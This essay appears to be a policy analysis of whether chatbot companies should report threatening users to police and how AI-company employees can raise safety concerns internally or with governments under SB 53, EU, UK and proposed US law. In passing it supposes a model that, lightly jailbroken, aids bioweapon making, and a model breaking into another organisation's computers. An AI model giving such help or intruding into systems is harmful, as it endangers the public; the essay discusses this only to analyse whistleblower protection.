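A lawsuit described by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) is closer to *Tarasoff*. A woman alleges that OpenAI failed to intervene while one of its users harassed her and eventually made explicit threats. If that is true, the company could have tried to protect a particular person.

In other cases the person in danger is the user. In *Gavalas v. Google*, a father suing over his son's suicide alleges that Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks and that the company never restricted it. Lior suggests that chatbot users, including adults, could name an emergency contact for such situations.

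The plaintiffs must also show that a report would have made a difference. Poddar's doctors called the police, who let him go after he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. In Tumbler Ridge, the attack came eight months after the ban. A visit from an officer might have led to help for the teenager or a search for weapons, or the officer might have accepted a similar promise and left.

The case for a duty to tell police is strongest when a company's staff have read a conversation and believe that someone is in serious danger, and much weaker when nobody at the company has read it.

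### How many innocent people a detector would flag

Suppose 1.2 billion people use a chatbot, and 120 of them are planning an attack. The company builds a detector that catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. These numbers are invented, and a real detector would probably do worse. This one would flag:

- 0.99 × 120 ≈ 119 people who are planning an attack
- 0.001 × 1,199,999,880 ≈ 1,200,000 people who are not

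The chance that a flagged person is planning an attack is 119 / 1,200,119, or about one in 10,000. The chance is this low, even though the detector rarely misclassifies anyone, because harmless users outnumber planners ten million to one.

The company could have people review the flags before it reports anyone. Suppose the reviewers forward 90% of the real planners and 1% of the innocent people who were flagged. The company could also report only threats that look imminent. Suppose 40% of the remaining planners and 1% of the remaining innocent people meet that standard.

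| What the company reports | Planners reported | Innocent people reported | Reports that are right | Planners missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag | 119 | 1,200,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| Flags that reviewers find credible | 107 | 12,000 | 1 in 113 | 13 |
| Credible threats that also look imminent | 43 | 120 | 1 in 4 | 77 |

At five minutes per flag, the review would take 100,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for 50 people. A large AI company could afford that. Police forces could not investigate 1.2 million people, and even 12,000 reports would create a lot of wasted work. Some reports would be about teenagers writing horror stories, and a visit from armed officers could go badly wrong.

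The imminence threshold makes the reports much more accurate but misses most of the planners, particularly those whose plans are months away. No threshold can catch someone who never mentions the plan to a chatbot. The middle row of the table is optimistic, because a reviewer reads the same text as the detector and may make the same mistakes. For example, both may miss a real plan that a user presents as fiction.

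These numbers are a good reason not to report every flag to the police, but a much weaker reason to stay silent once trained reviewers have read an account and found the threat credible. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say the company stayed silent after such a review.

### Privacy and the incentive not to look

Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argues that making chatbot companies liable for failing to report private conversations would undermine privacy and encourage companies to watch their users more closely. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, he compares this to asking Google to monitor and report on people's emails, a request he thinks most of us would be reluctant to make. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian advocacy group, warns that the regulations proposed after the Tumbler Ridge shooting could put private conversations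 with AI under state surveillance (JCCF, 2026).

A supporter of reporting could reply that OpenAI already scans conversations and that its staff had reviewed this account, so a duty to act on what they found would not require reading anything new. But a company afraid of lawsuits might scan more widely and report doubtful cases to protect itself. People with violent or suicidal thoughts might then stop telling a chatbot about them, and the chatbot could not direct them to help.

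Human review protects innocent people from the police, but it also reduces users' privacy. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of private conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

If companies are liable only for dangers they know about, liability could also lead them to stop monitoring users, since that is the easiest way to avoid it. Lior raises this problem and expects courts to reject such wilful blindness, now that companies have clear evidence that serious harm can happen. A court could ask what the company should have known, as the *Tarasoff* court did. But the more a company has to know about its users, the more it has to watch them, so this standard strengthens Geist's objection.

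US law requires online companies to report images of child sexual abuse to a national clearing house when they learn of them, but it does not require companies to search for the images. Many search anyway. This approach is harder to apply to violent talk because the images are illegal in themselves, while most violent talk is legal and a reviewer has to guess what the user intends.

A legislature could also make monitoring less risky for companies by protecting them from lawsuits if they review flagged accounts carefully and follow a published procedure in good faith. A company that switched off its monitoring would not qualify. California gives therapists similar protection when they make reasonable efforts to notify the victim and the police.

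### Who sets the threshold

In *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, the cybersecurity specialist David Bruno (2026) rejects a rule that would make companies report every disturbing conversation. He asks who should set the threshold for reporting, who checks it, and what happens when a warning falls just below it. He also argues that the public cannot tell whether a company's safety system works if the threshold is private.

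Canada's proposed response is Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June 2026. It would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content, set up protocols for crises involving suicide or violence, and publish safety plans with evidence that their measures work. A new Digital Safety Commission would oversee them. Neither Bruno nor CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) mentions a duty to call the police, so the bill could become law and still let companies decide whether to call.

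Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, wanted Ottawa to change the Criminal Code as well. The federal justice minister's office replied that existing criminal law already applies to technology companies. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, also thinks the current offences and Bill C-34 would be enough. Any reporting duty Parliament added would have to respect the protection against unreasonable search in Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) explains that a law authorising a search must not intrude on privacy more than is reasonably necessary.

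A company could publish its threshold for telling police without waiting for a law. It could state how serious, credible and imminent a threat must be, and give yearly totals for the accounts it flagged, reviewed and reported. It could also publish how many reports the police found justified and how many banned users came back. Because some users might study the rules to stay below the threshold, the company can keep secret the signals its detector looks for while publishing the standard its reviewers apply.

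An independent review body could make the hardest decisions instead of the company. If the company's reviewers wanted to call the police and its managers disagreed, the case would go to outside threat-assessment specialists, who would have to answer within hours. If the plaintiffs' account is right, this rule would have sent the Tumbler Ridge case outside OpenAI in June 2025. But even more people would read private conversations. A less intrusive body could check a random sample of unreported cases, with names removed. That would come too late for the people in those cases, but it could show that the company's threshold for reporting was too high.

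Either body would need the legal power to obtain records. In February 2026, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information about its policies and its chatbot's exchanges with the shooter. According to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), the company did not comply, and in September the commissioner ordered it to produce the documents. By the end of October, OpenAI was challenging the order in court.

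## How an employee raises a concern inside the company

In the Tumbler Ridge case, some OpenAI employees reportedly wanted to alert the authorities, but the company decided not to. Employees who are overruled can often raise the concern elsewhere in the company, through a compliance team, an anonymous reporting line or a board committee. The hypothetical tester would be in this position if her employer sided with the head of product.

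### Before reporting

An employee with a concern should probably start by seeing a lawyer who does not work for the company. This is the main advice in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people at AI companies who want to raise concerns. A lawyer can tell her which laws cover her complaint and check whether her contracts let the company take back her shares. It is safer to contact the lawyer from her own phone, because her employer may be able to read messages on a work device.

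She also needs to record the dates of the tests, the number of attempts, whom she told, what they answered and where the company keeps the logs, so that an investigator can find the logs without her taking them. Copying the logs is riskier. In its Raising Concerns Policy of 12 January, OpenAI (2026) treats taking documents outside its IT systems as theft "unless protected by law". Legal protection can depend on what a copy contains and who receives it, so she should ask the lawyer before making one.

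She may also doubt her own judgment, since two failures in forty could be normal for this kind of safeguard. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously and without revealing confidential information.

An employee worried about a release would do better to give the test result, name the rule in the company's framework that the release would break, and ask for a decision before the release date. A complaint that "nobody here cares about safety" gives an investigator almost nothing to check.

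### Whom to tell

OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary meetings and launch reviews, because the people there understand the context. Staff can also go to the Compliance team at any time, directly or through a reporting service called the Integrity Line, so an employee can complain about her manager without going through him or her.

How an employee words a complaint may matter a great deal, because OpenAI has one procedure for misconduct and another for "AI Safety Concerns". For misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and checks for conflicts of interest before assigning an investigator. The investigator collects documents, interviews people and decides whether anyone broke a law or policy. The employee normally gets an update within 30 days.

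When an OpenAI employee raises a safety concern, Compliance and subject experts check whether the right people made the decision in question with enough information. They may conclude that it was a properly made business decision, or pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI does not regard this review as a formal investigation, and the policy sets no deadline for it.

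If the tester worked at OpenAI and wrote that the safeguard was too weak, she would be raising a safety concern. If she wrote that managers knowingly ignored the framework's requirement for a stronger safeguard, she would be alleging an intentional breach of policy, which counts as misconduct. She should make that allegation only if she reasonably believes it, and in that case she should state it explicitly.

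### Whether to report anonymously

OpenAI says it cannot identify an anonymous reporter from the Integrity Line's metadata and can send her questions through the line without learning who she is. These protections help little if the contents of the report identify her. If only four people ran the pathogen tests, a description of the tests narrows the search to those four. She could rely on facts that a larger group has seen, such as a results summary sent to the whole safety team, but the report would then be less detailed.

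Anonymity can also make retaliation harder to prove. An employee who is dismissed after reporting anonymously will usually have to show that the company knew or suspected she had made the report. Signing her name puts her at greater risk of retaliation but gives her better evidence that the company knew.

### What reply to expect, and when to go further

The tester's release is 21 days away. OpenAI's 30-day update and the monthly update that California's SB 53 requires could both arrive after that. The European standard allows seven days for an acknowledgment and three months for feedback. A company could meet all of these deadlines and still not tell her the outcome until customers were using the model. She should therefore put the release date at the top of her report and ask who has the power to delay it.

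If she has heard nothing after a week, or the reply does not address the framework, she could write to the board committee. She has less reason to wait if people are in immediate danger, if the recipients are the people she is accusing, or if she has evidence that someone is deleting logs. OpenAI tells its staff that they may go to an outside authority at any time without telling the company first, but their legal protection depends on where they work and what they report.

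### What a sound channel needs

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades whistleblowing policies on 29 criteria, which the institute, a non-profit, based mainly on international standards and the EU's Whistleblowing Directive. Several of them would make a large difference to the tester:

- **Independence.** The investigators do not answer to the managers concerned. Otherwise the head of product might have a say in the inquiry into the release.
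- **A route to the board.** A report about an executive can reach directors without passing through other executives.
- **Deadlines.** The company acknowledges a report within seven days and gives feedback within three months.
- **Protection from retaliation.** The company bans specific acts, such as demotion and harassment, and keeps checking for them for at least a year after the investigation. OpenAI may check in 30 to 45 days after it closes certain cases, which could be too early to catch a bad annual review.
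- **Statistics.** The company tracks how many reports it gets, how they end and what happens to the people who made them.

AIWI's *AI Companies* argues that companies should also publish those statistics. It cites a 2024 study of about 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published figures on whistleblowing cases, so the practice is not unusual. A low number of reports could mean that little is going wrong or that staff are afraid to report, so AIWI also asks for surveys of trust in the channel.

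SB 53 makes some of these features compulsory for large developers. By AIWI's account, these developers must provide an anonymous channel, update the reporter every month, tell officers and directors about reports every quarter, handle allegations against senior leaders separately and inform staff of their rights. None of these duties requires a company to publish anything about the reports it receives. The required channel is for "covered employees", whose work involves critical safety risks, but OpenAI seems to open its line to everyone. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy did not commit to monthly updates, quarterly reports, notices of rights or separate handling of allegations against senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this in practice, but an employee could not tell from the policy.

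### What the companies have published

AIWI launched its "Publish Your Policies" campaign in July 2025. At the time, OpenAI was the only major AI developer that had published its whistleblowing policy. It had done so in October 2024, after a scandal over its non-disparagement agreements. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

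Anthropic published a policy that December. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the policy covers only suspected breaches of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and leaves other wrongdoing to unpublished policies. Anthropic posted an update on 24 March 2026. The table below combines the companies' published rules with what they told the Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until 3 June 2026.

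| Company | What the public can read | Who receives reports | Institute's average score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A general policy, expanded from 3 pages to 13 in January 2026 | Managers, Compliance, HR, Legal, the Integrity Line | 5.4 |
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its safety framework only | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the company's president if the report concerns that officer | 5.7 |
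| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct, but not its internal whistleblowing policies | Several channels, including one for reports about executives | 5.6 |
| Meta | A code of conduct and a harassment policy | Several channels, including an outside reporting service | 4.7 |
| xAI | No whistleblowing policy | Managers, Legal or HR, according to its 2025 survey answers | 1.0 |

The gaps between the top three scores mean very little. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy explicitly offers it. Full marks on that criterion would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6. OpenAI was the only one of the five companies to score points for acknowledging reports within seven days. Anthropic did better on provisions specific to AI safety, such as protecting staff who report that the company has deceived outside evaluators.

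Anthropic's arrangement has an obvious weakness, since the Responsible Scaling Officer helps run the policy and also receives complaints about how the company follows it. A report about the officer goes to the president, who is also an executive. The institute gave Anthropic zero on having a separate channel to the board for reports about executives. But AIWI credits Anthropic as the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing how its channel works.

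Google's score depends partly on answers that outsiders cannot check. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Google DeepMind pointed to the public code of conduct and said several internal policies also covered whistleblowing. The institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found no public-facing policy at DeepMind. Yet the institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Fortune (2025) shortly afterwards that Google had become more transparent about its policy. He may have meant Google had answered the survey.

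Meta is hard to place for a similar reason. The institute gave it eight out of ten for making its policy accessible, while AIWI in January counted it among the companies that had yet to publish one. Meta has published a code of conduct and a harassment policy that cover parts of the subject, so whether it has a published whistleblowing policy depends largely on whether these count as one. The institute's reviewers thought Meta's written rules were reasonable but said the company had undermined them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

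xAI told the institute in 2025 that its private policy covered violations of law. Unlike the other three companies that answered, it did not say that the policy covered breaches of its own safety framework. The omission may matter less in California, where breaking a published framework can already bring a large developer a fine.

### Whether staff know and trust their channels

AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at frontier companies and ran an anonymous survey. It reports that a "large share" did not know about or understand their company's channel for raising concerns. One respondent found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected a report to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken whistleblowing training.

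AIWI does not state on its campaign page how many people it questioned, how it found them or what share gave each answer. People who distrust their employer may also be more willing to talk to a whistleblowing group. The answers show that some staff are afraid to use the channels, but not how common this fear is.

Companies could find out fairly cheaply whether employees feel safe raising concerns by surveying them anonymously. The Future of Life Institute's example of good practice is a survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. An outside firm would be the best choice to run it, since employees who distrust the compliance team are unlikely to admit that to the team itself.

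Some evidence suggests that fear of internal channels is reasonable. AIWI cites research which found that more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. But most whistleblowers start by reporting internally. About three quarters of people who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had first tried to raise the matter inside their company. If both figures described the same group, people who reported internally first would be about three times as likely to suffer retaliation as people who went directly to an outside body.

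The figures do not describe the same group, so the true ratio could be quite different. Part of any difference would also arise because an employer cannot punish someone for a confidential report it never hears about.

### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what whistleblowers in other fields did and what happened to them. Beri and Baker randomly selected 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. They spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic sources.

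At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and at least 67% made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. At least 87% seemed to have a moral motive, although at least a third also held a grudge.

| What happened | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| First report went to someone inside the organisation | 50% |
| First report went to someone outside | 50% |
| Last report went to someone outside | At least 83% |
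| Whistleblower sought anonymity | 13% |
| Whistleblower suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Career saw little or no effect | 23–40% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |

In each range, the lower figure counts only the clear cases, and the higher figure adds cases where the evidence was missing. All four people who sought anonymity got it at first, but two later lost it.

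Beri and Baker point out that their sample contains only famous cases in which the report succeeded, so its 57–67% retaliation rate should not be read as the risk for any employee who reports a danger. Choosing cases at random from a list does not correct this if the list itself is unrepresentative.

Suppose 1,000 employees report a danger. In 900 cases managers fix the problem, nobody retaliates and no journalist hears about it. Newspapers cover the other 100 cases, and in 60 of those the employee suffers retaliation. A researcher who sampled from the newspapers would find a retaliation rate of 60%, but the true rate would be 6%. A list of notable whistleblowers could also understate the rate, because an employee who is fired after a report that achieves nothing is unlikely to appear on it.

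The sample is also small, so even as an estimate for the cases on these lists, 17 out of 30 has a margin of error of about ±18 percentage points.

The move towards outside recipients has better support, since Beri and Baker note that an earlier study found the same pattern without relying on famous cases. Their own figure for last reports probably exaggerates the move, because cases that a manager fixes after the first email end with an internal report and almost never become famous.

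The study is more useful for understanding why people hesitate. Fear of retaliation discouraged at least 43% of these whistleblowers, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on what they said. All of them reported anyway, so the colleagues who stayed silent may have had stronger fears or doubts. A ban on retaliation addresses only the fear. To convince employees that it will act on their concerns, a company has to show that earlier reports led to changes.

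### How channels fail

A reporting channel may fail because the people who run it also have to protect the company. Before OpenAI revised its policy, reports went through its legal team, which would have had to defend the company if a complaint became a lawsuit. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* called this a major conflict of interest. OpenAI has since given the central role to Compliance, though AIWI finds it unclear how independent that team is from the lawyers and executives.

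The company's promises may also be hard to enforce. Most American technology workers are employed "at will", meaning their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. AIWI warns that an employee may not be able to enforce an internal ban on retaliation in court. She may have to rely on whatever protection the law gives her.

Sometimes a company acts on a complaint only after it spreads beyond the official channel. In 2021 an employee of Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen AI models, accused her manager and a client of sexual assault. According to the Future of Life Institute, her internal complaints had no effect, and Alibaba fired the manager only after her account spread on its intranet and on social media. Three months later it fired her too, saying she had spread false information.

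It is often harder to tell whether a dismissal was related to a concern the employee had raised. In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination. Beiermeister told the *Wall Street Journal* that the allegation was "absolutely false", and OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

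The order of events does not show whether OpenAI retaliated. An employee who objects to a product may also have mistreated a colleague, or the company may be using the accusation as a pretext to remove a critic. An outsider would need to know when the discrimination complaint was made, who investigated it, whether the investigators had argued with her about the feature, and how OpenAI had treated similar complaints against other executives. She also seems to have objected as part of her job, and OpenAI's ban on retaliation should protect that as much as a report to the Integrity Line.

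An employee can be right about wrongdoing and still fail to prove at a public hearing that the company punished her for reporting it. Victoria Woodall, a senior sales employee at Google in Britain, reported a manager whom the company later dismissed for gross misconduct. She told a London employment tribunal that Google had then retaliated and made her redundant. Google replied that her redundancy was part of an ordinary restructuring, and the judge dismissed all three of her claims.

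## Which workers are protected when they report to a government

If the managers and the board side with the head of product, the tester can report her finding to a government. Her legal protection from retaliation depends largely on whether anyone has broken the law, because most American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegality. But a company can release a very dangerous AI model without doing anything illegal.

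*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research group LawAI, gives the example of a company whose own tests show that a model, with a little jailbreaking, can give extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests wants to tell the government. California's general whistleblower law would not protect that employee unless the release broke some law or regulation.

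The same problem arises with less extreme dangers. Gantt, a student at Harvard Law School, mentions models that make users emotionally attached to them and contribute to psychotic episodes. An employee who noticed this early might have had no lawbreaking to report, even though the danger was serious. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help the signatories of the 2024 *Right to Warn* letter, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

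### The laws compared

In law, a protected disclosure is a report that an employer may not punish a worker for making. The table compares the main laws on reports to a government, and also includes the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in the US Congress.

| Law | Who it covers | What they may report | Outside recipient | Belief required | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees in every industry | Breaches of a law or regulation | Any government or law enforcement agency | Reasonable cause | Damages, legal fees, a penalty of up to $10,000 paid to the employee |
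| SB 53, staff provisions | Frontier developers' employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | Dangers from catastrophic risks, even lawful ones; breaches of SB 53 | California's Attorney General or a federal authority | Reasonable cause | As above, plus court orders while the case continues |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Breaches of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | A public body, usually after trying the employer first | Reasonable belief | Reinstatement, lost pay, a penalty of up to $10,000, sometimes punitive damages |
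| US securities law and SEC rules | Anyone may report; the ban on retaliation covers employees | Possible breaches of securities law, such as misleading investors | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Reasonable belief | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal costs |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, trainees, former staff, job applicants | Actual or likely breaches of the AI Act | National authorities or the European AI Office | Reasonable grounds to believe the report is true | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
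| EU AI Office reporting tool (since November 2025) | People with a work connection to a provider of general-purpose models | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | AI Office | As for the Directive | None of its own |
| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 | Employees, agency workers and some contractors | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to anyone's health or safety | A regulator on an official list | Reasonable belief that the report is in the public interest and substantially true | Compensation with no upper limit |
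| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Breaches of federal law; poor responses to substantial and specific dangers; security lapses | Regulators, law enforcement, the US Attorney General, Congress | Reasonable belief | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

New York, Britain and Illinois protect ordinary workers who report a danger that breaks no law. LawAI cites the Illinois law as a better model. California protects only some employees who report such a danger, and only when it is extreme. This is a weakness because most frontier developers have their headquarters in California.

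### California's two laws

Section 1102.5 strongly protects employees who report illegality. Its text, which the Shouse Law Group reproduces, covers employees who uncover a violation as part of their job, so a company cannot argue that a tester is unprotected because she was only doing her work. It also covers employees whom the company suspects of reporting or expects to report. An employer may not punish someone for refusing to take part in something illegal, or retaliate against a whistleblower's relatives.

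SB 53 extended this protection indirectly by making several practices illegal for large developers, including ignoring their own safety frameworks and making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that any employee may therefore report these violations under the general law. For example, someone in marketing who saw a manager delete a bad result from a system card could go to the Attorney General.

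SB 53 also lets "covered employees" report certain dangers even if no law has been broken. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but LawAI finds it unclear who that includes. A court could limit the term to the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophes. It could also include everyone who works on information security, because one kind of incident involves unauthorised access to a model's weights. A company must inform covered employees of their rights, either with a notice in the workplace or in writing every year. If an employee personally receives the yearly notice, the company probably regards her as covered.

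The danger must also fit SB 53's narrow definition of catastrophic risk, which sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A model that gave excellent instructions for conventional bombs would not qualify, even if the bombs could kill hundreds of people, because conventional explosives are not among the listed weapons and a human would be directing the attack. LawAI used this example to criticize an earlier draft of SB 53, and the final text has the same gap.

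The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, reported that SB 53 mostly protects staff only after harm has occurred. That seems too pessimistic, because the law covers a "foreseeable and material risk", and a covered employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. But Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball", and an employee may still be reluctant to rely on her own estimate of how many people a model might kill.

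Employees can also lose protection because the standard for a retaliation claim under SB 53 is higher than the standard for using the company's anonymous reporting line. A covered employee may use the line if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she needs reasonable cause to have a retaliation claim. LawAI notes that she could use the line as the law intends, have her identity leak, and find that SB 53 does not protect her.

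SB 53 does not cover contractors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists their removal among the changes legislators made to address the bill's opponents. According to the San Francisco Public Press, legislators removed contractors between 2 and 5 September 2025, days before the final vote, even though contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry.

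An employee may not know whether SB 53 applies to her employer, because the test depends on how much computing power the company used in training, and companies often keep that figure secret. On 26 January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. More companies probably qualify now that models have grown.

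### What California can do with a report

If a covered employee reports a danger that breaks no law, the state may have little power to act. LawAI writes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. The Attorney General may pass the report to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government, which could lead to a hearing or a new law, but that could take much longer than the tester's three weeks.

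LawAI also says that reports to the Attorney General need not be kept confidential. But covered employees may use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, and according to the committee's account of existing law, officials must keep the caller's identity and her employer's name confidential during the initial review. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public-records law. From 1 January 2027 the Attorney General must publish anonymised totals every year.

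If the company retaliates, the employee must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor, meaning that it played some part in the decision. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons.

SB 53 also lets a covered employee ask a court for a temporary order, such as one that keeps her in her job during the case. She must show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge must also consider whether refusing the order would discourage her colleagues from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. Such an order could help her more than the $10,000 penalty, since LawAI doubts that a fine of that size will deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

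### When the company has misled investors

A US employee can also report to the SEC if the company has deceived its investors. Suppose it told them that every model met its safety framework, while managers knew that the pathogen safeguard did not. The SEC could treat this as securities fraud even if the company is private, because the rules against fraud also apply to private sales of shares. The SEC would need to take the false statement seriously, whether or not it was concerned about the pathogen.

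SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits impeding anyone from telling the SEC about a possible violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower rewards. In 2024 OpenAI's whistleblowers relied on the SEC's rules when their lawyers wrote to the agency about the company's exit contracts.

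In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act, which provides double back pay, protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who is fired after telling her manager but before reporting to the SEC has no claim under it. If she works for a publicly traded company, she may have a claim under the older Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but she normally has only 180 days to file it.

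### Europe and Britain

Dangerous conduct is more likely to be illegal in the European Union, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A company that knows of a severe danger and does almost nothing about it may therefore be breaking the law. An employee can report the danger by reporting the company's failure to deal with it.

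The Whistleblower Directive then protects her. It covers many more people than SB 53, including contractors, suppliers' staff, colleagues who help with a report and relatives who might suffer for it. It also protects reports of breaches that have not happened yet but are very likely to. Nobody can sign away these rights in a contract. If an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm at work, the employer has to prove that it had other good reasons. In California, she would first have to show that her report contributed to the decision.

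The AI Office opened its reporting tool on 24 November 2025. Whistleblowers can write in any official EU language, attach files, answer follow-up questions and receive updates, all without giving their names. The Directive and the national laws that implement it, rather than the tool, protect them from retaliation, and compensation varies between countries.

Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act protects a worker who reasonably believes that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger. It requires no minimum number of deaths and no breach of the law. But a worker who goes to a regulator must reasonably believe that the matter falls within that regulator's responsibilities, and Britain has no general AI regulator. The Information Commissioner handles personal data and the Health and Safety Executive handles workplaces, but neither is an obvious place to report a model that helps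 with pathogens.

### New York's call for tips

In September 2026 New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices to her office. They can do so anonymously through a secure portal, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), a local news report. Her alert did not mention any particular company or investigation.

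James can enforce the RAISE Act from 1 January 2027, but her office can already act on poor data security, fraud and hacking, including alleged breaches of the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. So the portal could help someone who knows that a company's model broke into another organisation's computers, which may be illegal even if it does not count as a critical safety incident.

The portal does not give workers in other states New York's protections. If a covered employee in California used it to report a danger that broke no law, SB 53 would probably not protect her, because it covers such reports only when they go to California's Attorney General or a federal authority. A report of illegal conduct would be safer, because section 1102.5 covers reports to any government agency.

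### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would give AI workers one federal whistleblower law in place of the current patchwork. More than 20 public interest groups urged Congress to pass it in June, according to Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers.

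The bill would protect reports about either of these:

- **An AI security vulnerability**, meaning a lapse that could let someone steal AI technology or let a foreign entity acquire it.
- **An AI violation**, meaning either a breach of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" when AI poses a substantial and specific danger to national security or to the public's health or safety.

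The bill would cover AI workers well beyond those at frontier developers, and it has no threshold of 50 deaths. Gantt gives the example of models that contribute to psychotic episodes, which he argues would count as a danger to public health under the bill but not as a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

A worker would have to show that her report contributed to the retaliation, as in California. She could win her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs. She would have six years from the retaliation to bring a claim, or three years from learning the relevant facts if that is later, up to ten years. Her employer could not use an arbitration clause or a confidentiality agreement to defeat her claim.

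### The disputed words

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) wrote *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis of the bill, for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank. They support the bill but want Congress to delete the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that the phrase would require an AI worker to establish both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. The federal law that protects government employees has no such phrase.

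Suppose the company adds a new filter the day after the tester complains, without checking whether it works. She then reports the danger to a federal agency, and the company fires her. The company could argue that it responded appropriately to her complaint, so her report was never protected. The bill does not define an appropriate response, and Gitau and colleagues expect courts to take years to settle what the term means.

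It would be better to delete the phrase, because an employee often cannot see everything that managers have done about a danger, and the company can choose which parts of its response to show a court. The burden may be lighter than Gitau and colleagues suggest, since the worker needs only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. The phrase might usefully discourage people from reporting problems that a company is already fixing, but a regulator can close the file if the reported problem has been fixed.

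### Who would still be left out

The first gap AIWI lists concerns outside evaluators. They often work for non-profits that partner with an AI company, so they are neither employees nor contractors of the company, but they may still see it hide a bad result. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone who receives access to a non-public AI system, or to safety information about it, under a written agreement.

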